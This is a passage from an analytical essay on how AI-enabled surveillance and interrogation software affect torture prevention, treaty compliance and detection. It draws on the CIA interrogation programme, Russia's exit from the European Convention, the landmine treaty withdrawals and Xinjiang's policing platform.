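In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council, "We need independent verification", according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. He also called for governments to agree on common limits, as Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports. Türk was mainly concerned with the safety of increasingly powerful AI systems. An inspector in a police station would have the narrower task of verifying what officers did to a particular person with a particular program.

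The Optional Protocol already gives inspectors some of the access they would need to examine AI systems. A log of when a stress monitor ran and what it showed is information about a detainee's treatment, so inspectors have a good argument that the police must hand it over. The argument is weaker for the program's source code or the data its developers used, which a company may hold in another country. The protocol also covers only people the state has detained. It would help the man in front of the stress monitor and the young man detained on a risk score, but not the lawyer a security service is blackmailing or the families with blocked bank cards.

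Inspectors must first learn that the software exists. A camera that measures a detainee's pulse can look like any other camera, and the program that analyses the footage may run in a ministry building elsewhere. The police could also film an ordinary interview and analyse it later. Detainees may not know about any of this, so inspectors would do better to ask for purchase orders, maintenance contracts and training materials, and to check where the station's cameras send their data.

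### Reading the records

Suppose the inspectors find the system and obtain its logs. The custody register shows that a man slept from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., but the software recorded sessions with him at 2.10 and 4.40 a.m. He tells the inspectors privately that officers woke him twice. Together, the register, the logs and his account are far stronger evidence than his word alone, and the inspectors can compare them without understanding how the software estimates stress.

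To examine an AI system used in an interrogation, inspectors or courts would need to know which version the police had used. Companies update software often, so a test of the version installed in June may reveal little about the one used in March. They would also need to know the settings. If officers can choose how much stress triggers an alert, they could use the same program to decide when to give a detainee a break or when to press harder.

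In 2025, the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search for faces in their national database. At one setting, the software returned a false match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The judges in the *Bridges* case, which concerned a different system, had no such figures. The laboratory could measure the bias because it had the software and a set of faces whose identities it knew.

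To repeat such a test on interrogation software, inspectors would need the vendor's help and someone qualified to run it. Most visiting teams are largely lawyers, doctors and people with experience of prisons. The subcommittee can bring outside experts, although the state may object to a particular one. The vendor may refuse to cooperate, as the company in *Bridges* did. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, Türk's office reported that excessive trade-secret claims are an obstacle to justice and recommended that states invest in independent risk assessment.

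The table lists what inspectors could learn from records, and how a state could stop them.

| What inspectors want to know | Records that could answer it | How the police could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a station uses the software | Purchase orders, maintenance contracts, network records | Pay from a secret budget, or analyse recordings elsewhere |
| When and for how long officers questioned someone | Software logs, custody register, video, medical notes | Switch off logging, or question him in an unofficial place |
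| What the software told the officers | Version history, settings, saved screens | Install a different version before the visit |
| What the developer built it to do | Manuals, sales material, source code, the developer's own tests | Rely on the vendor's claim of trade secrets |
| Why the officers used it | Written orders, messages, performance targets | Give the orders orally |

Police performance targets deserve more attention. Survivors told Edwards, in her role as the UN's rapporteur on torture, that authorities in some countries judged police by the share of cases they cleared, and that the targets were so unrealistic that officers had a reason to force quick confessions (Edwards, 2026, *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*). A station that bought a stress monitor to meet such a target would be a good place to inspect first.

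The police could also rig a test. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Interrogation software could have a mode for visitors that hides the advice on when to wake a detainee. Inspectors who arrived without warning and copied the program already in use would be harder to fool than those who watched a demonstration.

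But even an honest test of the software would miss most of what matters about coercion, because officers can use an accurate, unbiased monitor to break a detainee's will. Inspectors would learn more about how officers had used it from the detainee's account, the log times and the officers' messages than from the source code. The safeguards that Carver and Handley ranked highest would also help, because a lawyer present in the first hour could see the camera and ask what it was for.

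## How do governments back out of commitments they have made?

A government can coerce people without leaving the treaty that prohibits it. Article 31 of the Torture Convention lets a member withdraw on a year's notice, but governments that torture have generally stayed in. They have instead redefined what they had promised, hidden what they did or changed their methods. Open withdrawal makes more sense for conduct that is hard to hide, such as manufacturing and stockpiling landmines.

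### Reinterpretation and secrecy in the United States

The United States narrowed the Torture Convention on the day it joined. With its ratification in 1994 it filed an "understanding", a statement of how a state reads a treaty. On this reading, mental suffering is torture only if it amounts to prolonged harm with one of four causes:

- severe physical pain, or the threat of it
- drugs or other procedures meant to disrupt the senses or personality profoundly, or the threat of them
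- a threat of imminent death
- a threat that someone else will soon suffer death, severe pain or such procedures

Congress put the same list into criminal law. Article 1 of the convention has no such list, and the difference would matter for AI-enabled coercion. The list does not cover a threat to show a lawyer's intimate photographs to her parents, however much she suffers. If officers used a stress monitor to keep waking a man, he would have to show that they meant to disrupt his mind profoundly and that the harm lasted.

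The understanding had no obvious effect on interrogations in 1994, but lawyers later made use of it. On 1 August 2002, less than a year after the attacks of 11 September, the Justice Department issued two memos. In the first, its lawyers adopted the narrow reading of "intent" described earlier. They also wrote that, to count as torture, physical pain had to match the pain of an injury such as organ failure, and mental harm had to last for months or years. Congress, they added, could not stop a president from ordering such interrogations in wartime. The second memo approved ten methods for use on one CIA prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, including waterboarding, sleep deprivation and confinement in a small box.

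The law had some force at this stage, because CIA officers feared prosecution enough to want written approval first. The memos gave them that approval, and with it far more protection than the convention gave their prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. PBS's *The CIA Torture Report* describes how interrogators waterboarded him 83 times and kept him in boxes for nearly 300 hours.

Staff of the Senate intelligence committee later spent more than three years reviewing over six million pages of CIA material (MPR News, *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program*, 2014). They counted at least 119 prisoners, though the CIA had told officials there were 98. They also found that interrogators had used the harsh methods on at least 39 prisoners, while the CIA's figure was 30 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Senate report*, 2014). The CIA had wrongfully held at least 26 of the 119, including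 a man with an intellectual disability whom it detained only to pressure a relative. The true totals may never be known because the agency kept such poor records (Los Angeles Times, *Graphic report on CIA interrogations, torture released by Senate panel*, 2014).

The investigators did not use the word torture, but Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said that the CIA had tortured its prisoners under "any common meaning of the term", as The Independent reported. She also said that the programme had violated American law and treaty obligations.

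Most of the abuse happened early in the programme. The CIA captured 113 of the 119 prisoners between 2002 and 2004, and all but one of the harsh interrogations took place before April 2006, according to the television station KEYT. By then the programme was no longer fully secret. Newspapers had published photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq in the spring of 2004, and the first memo leaked that June. Jack Goldsmith, who had since taken over the office that wrote the memo, withdrew it within weeks. A year later, he and Eric Posner argued that human rights treaties hardly influence governments.

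Withdrawing the memo did not end the programme. The replacement, issued in December 2004, dropped the comparison with organ failure, but the Justice Department's lawyers added in a footnote that their earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new memo. In May 2005 the department approved the main methods again. Its lawyers argued around the duty to prevent ill-treatment in the Convention against Torture partly by using the American reservation of 1994, which tied that duty to the US constitution. They reasoned that the constitution did not protect foreigners whom the CIA held abroad.

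Congress closed that gap in December 2005 by banning cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, wherever they were held. In June 2006 the Supreme Court held that the basic protections of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on the conduct of war, applied to al-Qaeda prisoners. President Obama ordered an end to the remaining practices in January 2009 and limited all interrogators to the methods in the army's manual. Congress made that limit law in 2015.

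The Torture Convention contributed to the reversal, since it had already committed the United States to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. But leaked documents, an election and a different set of treaties contributed at least as much. It is hard to say how much later the reversal would have come if the United States had never ratified the convention.

The convention had the least effect on punishment. It requires members to submit cases of torture to their prosecutors, and it rules out superior orders as a justification. In 2009 the attorney general said that the Justice Department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith within its legal advice. A federal prosecutor, John Durham, reviewed the treatment of 101 prisoners, fully investigated two deaths and brought no charges. The department's ethics office concluded that John Yoo and Jay Bybee, the main writers of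 the first memo, had committed professional misconduct. A senior official reduced the finding to poor judgment, and Bybee remained a federal appeals judge, a post he had held since 2003.

Other countries faced some of the legal consequences instead of the United States. After American judges refused to hear his lawsuit, Khaled el-Masri took Macedonia to the European Court of Human Rights for handing him to the CIA. In 2012 the court found that he had been tortured at Skopje airport, held Macedonia responsible and awarded him €60,000.

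In the decision rule from earlier, a government coerces when B is greater than d × s × C. Fear of another attack raised B, the expected benefit. Secret prisons abroad lowered d, the chance of detection, and the memos lowered s, the chance that a penalty would follow. B depended on officials' belief in 2002 that the interrogations would work, not on whether they did. The Senate investigators later concluded that the interrogations had produced no useful intelligence, while six of the committee's seven Republicans replied that the programme had saved lives.

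### Methods that leave no marks

The political scientist Darius Rejali's central argument in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) is that public monitoring pushes police and soldiers who want to keep torturing towards methods that leave few marks. Inspectors, doctors and judges look for injuries, so torturers have a reason to avoid causing them. Rejali calls methods such as electric shocks, forced standing, near-drowning and sleep deprivation "clean" torture, because they can cause extreme pain and leave little to photograph. He expects to find these methods first in democracies, because they have a freer press and more independent courts.

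A case from Chicago shows why police have an incentive to use torture that leaves few marks. Over about two decades from the early 1970s, more than 100 people, nearly all of them Black, accused the detective Jon Burge and officers under him of torture. Many described electric shocks from a hand-cranked device, or a plastic cover held over the face. In February 1982 the officers arrested Andrew Wilson for murdering two policemen. Wilson said that they shocked him and held him against a hot radiator. He had burns and cuts afterward, and a jail doctor wrote to the head of the police to ask for an investigation. In 1987 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out his confession because the state could not explain his injuries, though a second jury convicted him without it. Men who had suffered only shocks or suffocation had much less physical evidence to show a judge. In 2010 a jury convicted Burge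 of lying about the torture, but the time limit for charging him with the torture itself had passed.

For evidence, Rejali traces the history of particular torture devices and positions through police forces, prisons, armies and colonies. He finds that the British, French and Americans used many of the clean techniques before they became common elsewhere. These techniques then spread widely from the 1960s and 1970s, when Amnesty and other groups began to monitor torture around the world. He finds little support for the rival explanation that torturers changed methods because science had given them better ways to get information.

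The timing fits his argument, but Fariss's point about stricter annual reports applies here too. Some of the apparent spread of clean torture may be better detection, because monitors who look harder find more of what was already happening. The history also doesn't show whether monitoring changed the total amount of torture. Police who give up clubs because a doctor might see the bruises may torture just as many people in other ways, or they may torture fewer because clean methods take more time and practice.

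The CIA programme supports only part of the theory. Waterboarding, sleep deprivation and confinement in small boxes are clean methods, but the CIA used them in secret prisons closed to outside inspectors, so it had few monitors to deceive. The lawyers' definition seems to have mattered more. Under that definition, only pain like that of organ failure counted as physical torture, so an interrogator who wanted to stay within the advice would choose methods that do no such damage. The legal definition of torture can therefore change which methods interrogators choose, even where nobody inspects the prisons.

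Governments that switch to torture methods that leave no marks may not cause less suffering. In a study published in 2007, Metin Başoğlu and colleagues interviewed 279 torture survivors from the former Yugoslavia and found that psychological manipulation, humiliation and forced standing caused about as much distress as physical torture. Having suffered physical torture also did not predict worse trauma years later. Many survivors had been through both kinds, which makes their effects hard to separate.

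Coercion by software does not even require a cell. One form is what Perez-Sales calls "e-carceration", in which the state confines people at home and tracks them with electronic devices. A government criticised for jailing protesters could release them all, fit them with ankle tags and set the software to report anyone who visits a friend from the movement. Its prison figures would improve, and inspectors would find the cells empty. Most of the protesters would probably prefer this to prison, but their movement might be no freer, since they still could not meet.

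### Russia leaves the European Convention

Russia ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1998. For most of the next 24 years it paid the compensation that the court in Strasbourg ordered, but often didn't change the practice that had caused the complaint. In 2020 it amended its constitution to let its own judges declare international rulings unenforceable. In March 2022, within three weeks of invading Ukraine, it announced it was leaving the Council of Europe, and the Council expelled it the next day. The convention stopped binding Russia on 16 September 2022, when more than 17,000 complaints were still pending.

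One of them came from Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. According to Inimõiguste giid's *Glukhin v. Russia*, police found pictures of his protest on the messaging service Telegram while routinely monitoring the internet. By his account, they identified him from screenshots with face recognition, collected footage from the stations he had used, and several days later used live face recognition to find and arrest him. Moscow had already connected more than 3,000 cameras to a live face recognition system by September 2017 and put more in the underground the next spring, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia*. A Russian court fined him for protesting without notice.

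Glukhin had no direct evidence that the police had used face recognition, and the judges accepted that this was hard for him to prove. They inferred that the police had used it because they saw no other explanation for how fast the police had found him and because Russia did not deny it, according to *European Court of Human Rights*, a summary on the refugee information site ecoi.net.

The court ruled in July 2023, almost ten months after the convention had ceased to bind Russia, but it still had jurisdiction because the arrest took place before then. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, call it the court's first judgment on the technology. The judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. The court's notice, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023), calls the use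 of his data "particularly intrusive". But as Cocito (2024) points out in *Glukhin v. Russia*, the judges did not hold that face recognition as such is inconsistent with fundamental rights.

The ruling did little for Glukhin. The judges awarded him €9,800, but under a law President Putin signed in June 2022, Russia does not carry out Strasbourg judgments issued after 15 March of that year. A protester whom the same cameras identify today cannot take her case to Strasbourg. She can complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee, but it cannot enforce its views. In September 2025 Putin also signed a law to leave the separate European treaty under which inspectors had visited Russian prisons. The judgment is more useful to protesters in the Council's 46 remaining member states, where lawyers can cite it in court.

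Russia left because of a war that had nothing to do with face recognition, not because the court was constraining its police. The government had lived with adverse rulings for two decades by paying the compensation the court ordered. When Russia left, people like Glukhin lost access to the court.

### Russia's neighbours and the landmine ban

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is one of the more successful arms treaties. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), which draws on an annual count by campaigners, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

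Five countries that border Russia have now left the Mine Ban Treaty. No humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). Each country had to give six months' notice, during which the ban still applied.

| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
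| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

The remaining members of the Ottawa Mine Ban Convention expressed "regret" over the withdrawals at their annual meeting in December 2025. New Zealand, Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama thought this wording too weak. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again. Finland's president has said the country will stockpile them and not use them in peacetime (Fakti's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Mine Ban Convention* (2026)).

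A treaty can change what governments do until fear or war makes the forbidden thing worth more to them than the consequences of having it. These exits therefore don't prove that the treaties never worked. A treaty fails in that sense when the consequences of breaking it are too minor to restrain its members from the start.

Finland is a clear case of a government backing out because the banned weapon became more valuable to it. It has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and had long refused to join the mine ban treaty because it wanted mines to defend that border. It joined in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015. Suppose that mines were worth 10 to Finland in those years and that the harm to it from breaking the ban would have been 15. After the invasion of Ukraine, mines might have been worth 40, and Finland would have wanted them back even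 if that harm had doubled. Still, the treaty had kept a million mines out of its arsenal for about ten years.

A commentary on ReliefWeb disputes that the mines were worth so much. Published shortly before the Baltic states gave notice, it argues that their withdrawal was more about showing resolve than adding a useful weapon. If so, leaving was part of the benefit, since a government that publicly gives up a humanitarian commitment shows Moscow how seriously it takes the threat.

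Ukraine could not leave the mine ban treaty by withdrawing, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the country is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this. Monitors have since found that Ukraine is using mines despite the ban as it fights Russia's invasion, and that Russia, which never joined the treaty, is using them on a large scale (ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)).

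By the same test, the American torture programme is a mixed case. Fear raised the benefit that officials expected from torture. But if that benefit had only outweighed the consequences of breaking the Torture Convention, someone would still have faced those consequences, and the people who authorised the programme faced almost none. Obama said that the methods had badly damaged America's standing and its dealings with allies (Time), but that harm fell on the country and later governments. An official who faces the same choice after the next attack could reasonably conclude that the personal risk is small.

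### An empty chair in Geneva

A government can also stay in its treaties but stop answering questions about them. In August 2025, the United States said it would not take part in its Universal Periodic Review, in which governments question each other about human rights, and it sent nobody to the session that November. The Human Rights Council moved the session to 10 November 2026, hoping Washington would change its mind, but the United States again sent nobody. A State Department spokesperson called the council an "irredeemable body", according to ABC News' *The US to become first nation* (2026).

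A country can stop its review by staying away, because the UN Human Rights Council's rules don't allow a review to go ahead without it. Israel missed its review in January 2013 but attended a new session that October. The United States is the first country to have missed the process twice. EconoTimes' *U.S. Skips U.N. Human Rights Review for Second Straight Year* (2026) reports that the council has put off deciding how to respond until early 2027. Campaigners want action sooner. ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) calls for closer scrutiny of the United States, and the American Civil Liberties Union and its allies have asked the UN's human rights chief to report on the country early next year.

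The United States broke no treaty by being absent, because the review rests on a UN General Assembly resolution. It is still bound by the Torture Convention, including the duty to report to the convention's expert committee. American detainees probably lose little directly, since Schmidt found no effect of these reviews on torture or political killings.

The larger risk is that other governments will copy the United States. Many of them dislike being questioned and have attended partly because everyone else did. If a country can stay away twice without consequences, a government with more to hide has little reason to send a delegation to hear three and a half hours of criticism. The council's decision in 2027 will therefore matter more for those governments than for the United States.

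### Leaving openly or cheating quietly

Withdrawing openly from a treaty has some advantages over violating it secretly. Parliaments in the Baltic states debated and voted before their governments gave notice that they were leaving the landmine ban, and a later parliament could vote to rejoin. Everyone knows which states the ban still binds, and its wording means what it did before. When the Justice Department instead reinterpreted the definition of torture, it left an interpretation that other governments could borrow. Accepting Ukraine's suspension of the landmine treaty would have set a similar precedent, allowing any member to suspend its obligations as soon as it went to war, so the other members were right to reject it, however much they sympathised.

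For victims of coercion, though, quiet violation is often less harmful than open withdrawal. A state that secretly breaks a treaty is still bound by it, so a judge can throw out a forced confession, inspectors can ask for the custody register, and a later government can prosecute. Pinochet and Habré both faced arrest under the Convention against Torture, which their governments, or the countries where they had taken refuge, had joined without expecting it to be used this way. Open withdrawal makes such remedies harder to obtain. Glukhin at least got a judgment from the European Court of Human Rights, but someone arrested for protesting in Moscow today can no longer bring a case there. One withdrawal may also encourage others. Lithuania left the treaty against cluster munitions in March 2025, and less than a year later five countries had left the landmine ban. However, they all feared Russia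 and might have left without an example to follow.

Governments will mostly either leave a treaty or stay in and evade it, whichever is easier. Finland could hardly have built a mine factory in secret, so it had to leave the mine ban treaty or do without mines. An interior ministry that wanted to keep its stress monitors despite a ban could rename them "detainee welfare systems" and carry on using them, and its government would not have to announce that it was leaving a treaty in order to coerce people. A ban on AI-enabled coercion could therefore keep all of its members and still lose much of its effect. Blocking the bank cards of a whole minority would be harder to disguise, and a government determined to do that might have to defend it openly or leave.

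## What does AI change about the costs of coercion and the chance of being caught?

Under the decision rule from earlier, a government keeps using its stress monitors after a ban if the benefit, B, is greater than the expected penalty, d × s × C. In the earlier example, B was 10, and a treaty stopped the coercion by raising s, the chance that a penalty follows detection, from 0.1 to 0.3. That raised the expected penalty from 5 to 15. AI could change each of these terms. It could also make coercion cheaper, so B here means the benefit after paying for officers and equipment.

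### Knowing whom to coerce

A dictator rarely knows who his most determined opponents are, because people who fear him hide their views. He can keep most of the population content with pensions, clinics and farm subsidies, but that is expensive. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, argues that digital surveillance lets the police identify the few people likely to organise a protest, so the dictator can arrest them and spend less on pleasing everyone else.

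Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached different counties at different times. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist booked a train to Beijing to present a petition, the local police received an automatic alert and could stop him. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties, in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

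Counties that completed the first phase early spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts than Xu estimates they otherwise would have. The range comes from two statistical methods that should err in opposite directions. Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in the same counties. The shortfall was about 60 per cent larger than the extra security spending, so the counties were not simply moving money from one budget to the other.

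The cameras were associated with about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year, compared with an average of 0.13. Across the pilot counties, that comes to about 60 more known prisoners a year. The true number is probably higher, because Xu relied on names that human rights groups had managed to collect. The difference had disappeared by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most of the activists, or because activists had learned to hide. Much of the system consisted of databases and keyword searches, which few people would now call AI.

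In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), police purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy more where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which helps to determine where protests break out when there is unrest elsewhere in China. In a prefecture with an average amount of police face recognition, a one-standard-deviation shift towards weather that favours protest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more of the technology, the same shift raised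 unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect fell by at least half, though cameras alone made no difference. Face recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not reduce the effect, which counts against the idea that well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests.

The result is good evidence that the technology helps to suppress protest. But the purchases, unlike the weather, did not vary by chance, so some other difference between the prefectures could still explain part of the effect. The main estimate for face recognition without cameras is also only just statistically significant. And we cannot infer from a drop in protests how much coercion caused it. The police may have arrested the organisers, or people may have seen the cameras and stayed at home. Beraja and colleagues do not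 claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Surveillance may also become less effective over time. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reconsider the risk of disobeying. A government could keep people afraid of disobeying by punishing them often enough, but that would add to its costs.

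None of these studies measures B on the scale used in the example, but they make it plausible that AI raises B. A large enough rise would stop the treaty from deterring the government, even if nothing else changed. If better targeting raised B from 10 to 16, the government would resume coercion despite an expected penalty of 15.

### From data to detention in Xinjiang

Since late 2016, China has held up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in "political education" camps in Xinjiang, its north-western region. A policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped officials choose whom to detain. It gathers data from checkpoints, cameras, phones, petrol stations and electricity meters, and flags people to the authorities.

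*China's Algorithms of Repression* (Human Rights Watch, 2019) is based on a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform. Human Rights Watch hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer the app. It found that the authorities treated much ordinary behaviour as suspicious, such as using more electricity than normal, carrying a phone registered to someone else, or often avoiding the front door. They also treated 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. When the platform detected something irregular, the app prompted an officer to investigate. Human Rights Watch could not log in to the central servers, so it learned what the platform flagged but not exactly how it combined the data.

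A secret police bulletin obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) shows what happened to the people the platform flagged in one week of June 2017. The platform produced 24,412 names. Officials sent 15,683 people to camps and formally arrested another 706, so about two in three lost their liberty. They put a further 2,096 under preventive surveillance, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. They could not find some of the others, and some had died while other people went on using their identity cards.

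Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the Aksu List, a leaked spreadsheet that names more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture and gives the reasons for their detention. According to one woman's entry, the platform flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number, and her sister answered. Officials had detained other people for repeatedly switching off their phones, for studying the Quran in the 1980s, or for being young and "generally untrustworthy". They cited terrorism or extremism for about one in ten detainees, but did not allege that any of these people had planned or committed violence.

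Police and other officials made these decisions without prosecutors or judges. Like the young man held on a risk score, the detainees had no lawyer and no way to dispute what the software had inferred.

It is harder to say how many people would have stayed free without the platform. An official who had worked with it told Human Rights Watch that local areas had arrest quotas, and that he and his colleagues began to detain drunkards, "people who are lazy" and people who argued with their neighbours. A government that sets quotas will fill them even without software. The decision to intern people on this scale was political, but the platform probably made the campaign faster and more thorough, and it gave officials a reason to record for each person.

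### How many people coercion needs

Ordinary coercion takes many people. Informers supply names, officers make arrests, guards hold prisoners and clerks file the papers, and any of them might refuse, leak or later testify. If each participant has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing an operation in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 39 per cent with 50 participants (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) and about 10 per cent with ten.

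Xu argues that digital surveillance needs fewer people than the surveillance practised by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, so a dictator doesn't have to build a large bureaucracy that might turn against him. Beraja and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that police forces hired fewer officers a year after buying face recognition, and that a larger share of recruits went to desk jobs. But hiring fewer officers may not reduce the number of people who know about the coercion, and someone at a desk may see more of it than someone on patrol.

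In Xinjiang, the platform created an enormous amount of work by sending officials to check on people at home. The official who spoke to Human Rights Watch said that they could never have finished if they had taken every task seriously, so they began to ask leading questions. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields, and when he said yes, they recorded that all was well. The official was not sure whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness, but the leading questions must have kept some people out of the camps.

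A government can also use software against this kind of evasion. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks and let their superiors follow their progress. An officer could once look away without anyone noticing, but to do so now he has to enter a false answer into a system his superiors can check.

So far, software has taken over some of the watching and choosing, and it supervises some of the people who do the rest. People still make the arrests, guard the cells and ask the questions. None of this evidence concerns a machine that conducts interrogations alone, as McAllister imagined. Such a machine would go much further, because it would remove the human interrogator, the witness who knows most about what happened in the room.

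### Detection and blame

AI-enabled coercion is often hard to detect because it leaves no injury and the victim may not know that software was involved. *Knowing Is Disturbing*, by Guo and Kostka, says that governments, particularly authoritarian ones, largely conceal digital surveillance and censorship from the public. Perez-Sales treats deniability as part of these methods' power.

Suppose switching from beatings to software cuts d, the chance of detection, from 0.5 to 0.2, while s stays at 0.3. The expected penalty falls from 15 to 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6, which is less than the benefit of 10. The government therefore starts coercing people again, even though the treaty, the courts and the penalty have not changed. With these numbers, the treaty stops deterring the government once d falls below one third.

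Divided responsibility can also lower s. Suppose a health ministry collects people's records, a data broker sells their location histories, a company combines the two into a score, an interior ministry sets the threshold, and an officer makes an arrest when an alert appears. The company can say it only sold a tool, the officer can say he trusted the score, and the interior ministry can say it never chose the man who was arrested. The health officials may have collected their data years earlier for a good purpose. If dividing responsibility this way cut s from 0.3 to 0.15, the expected penalty would be 3, less than it was before the treaty.

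The companies behind the Xinjiang platform are an example of such a chain. A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, supplied the platform. HBFEC developed the app while it was wholly owned by CETC, which sold most of its stake in 2017. Human Rights Watch wrote to both CETC and HBFEC and had received no answer when it published its findings. ICIJ's *Uighur repression turbocharged by technology, confidential documents show* also links Huawei and Megvii to the wider surveillance programme. Still, the Chinese state could hardly claim that a vendor it owns had gone rogue, so divided responsibility better protects a government that buys from private companies abroad.

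More governments can do that, partly because unrest in China has helped firms develop the products. Beraja and colleagues found that firms which won police contracts after local unrest had produced about ten more pieces of software two years later, an increase of nearly half. These firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The researchers identified 176 export deals by Chinese face-recognition firms. The same sources also include a German company that sold security equipment for a bridge in China and an Israeli one that supplied Brazil's federal police. These records don't show whether the buyers used the products to coerce anyone.

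There is less evidence about how AI affects C, the harm a penalty would do. AI might reduce C, because a screenshot of a risk score would probably cause less outcry than a photograph of an injured prisoner. But it could also increase C, because the database behind a detention campaign may give a prosecutor a case against the people who ordered it, while proof of one beating supports a case against only a few officers.

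### The evidence that software leaves

Software can also expose coercion, contrary to what the argument so far assumes. Officers who beat a suspect do not normally write it down. In the Aksu List, officials recorded each person's name, the date of detention, the camp or cell, and the reason. The platform had stored the length of the woman's foreign calls to the second. Few torture victims have had such detailed evidence of what the state did to them and why.

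Digital files are also easy to copy. A single anonymous source supplied the Aksu List, so a smaller staff does not guarantee secrecy if each person can leak 2,000 names. *The Karakax List* describes another leaked file, with records on 311 interned people whose relatives had gone abroad and not returned. The Aksu List records why officials detained people, while the Karakax file records how they decided whether to release them. The police app also became evidence once someone outside the police had a copy.

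Leaked files still need to be checked. Uyghurs living abroad recognised 18 names on the Aksu List, one such file, as close relatives. Human Rights Watch also compared nearly 200 identity numbers with an official Chinese blacklist and found two matches, about as many as it expected, and traced 14 of the 27 Chinese mobile numbers to WeChat accounts. China called other leaked documents, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, "pure fabrication and fake news". Such denials may become more convincing now that anyone can use AI to generate a false document, so checks against people and records outside the file will matter more.

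Vendors also open these systems to outside pressure and scrutiny, because they have customers and suppliers in other countries. The United States restricted exports to CETC and HBFEC in August 2018, though for national security rather than human rights reasons. Chinese political prisoners have also filed two lawsuits against the American company Cisco over its networking equipment in the Golden Shield system. Xu uses those lawsuits as evidence of how the police tracked dissidents, so a suit can expose a system even if the plaintiffs lose. Courts sometimes reject secrecy about software too. The United Nations cites a 2017 American ruling as finding that refusing to release the data behind an algorithm violated the right to due process.

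AI can also help investigators. Perez-Sales lists cases where people have used it to find destroyed villages in satellite images of Darfur, monitor violence in Myanmar and track death penalty cases. It can translate and sort testimony, and filter graphic images so that investigators don't have to look at every one. Without it, a small organisation with 10,000 hours of recorded interviews might never get through them. Software can miss or misread things, and Perez-Sales wants it to support investigators rather than replace them.

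Satellite images helped to expose the camps in Xinjiang, which China tried to keep secret. From late 2017 journalists and academics combined the images with government purchasing documents and witness accounts. In October 2018 the region's governor acknowledged the camps, calling them "professional vocational training institutions".

If logs, leaks and better investigation kept d at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the expected penalty in the example would be 12, and the government would still have reason to stop. The more realistic figure depends on the kind of coercion. A satellite can photograph a camp with guard towers but not a stress monitor in a police station. A platform that thousands of officials use is far more likely to leak than a threat that one officer sends from an anonymous account. AI therefore probably makes a single act of coercion harder to detect and a large programme easier to document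 afterwards.

Coercion may be exposed only long after it happens. In one week of June 2017, officials in Xinjiang sent 15,683 people to detention camps. ICIJ published the bulletin recording this more than two years later, too late to help them. Detection also achieves little without a penalty. By 2019 the world knew a great deal about Xinjiang, but China has no independent courts to hear the victims, and it has opted out of the Torture Convention's provisions for inquiries and for lawsuits by other member states.

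### Which findings about torture carry over

Much of the research on ordinary torture should apply to AI-enabled coercion, because older methods continue alongside the new ones. Former detainees from the Xinjiang camps told of beatings, water torture and rape, according to ICIJ. Software helped choose the victims, but people abused them in familiar ways. A lawyer in the first hours of detention would help protect someone from a beating whether an informer or an algorithm had led the police to him. Quotas also seem to have similar effects. Arrest quotas in Xinjiang pushed officials to detain people at random, much as unrealistic clearance targets push police elsewhere to force confessions.

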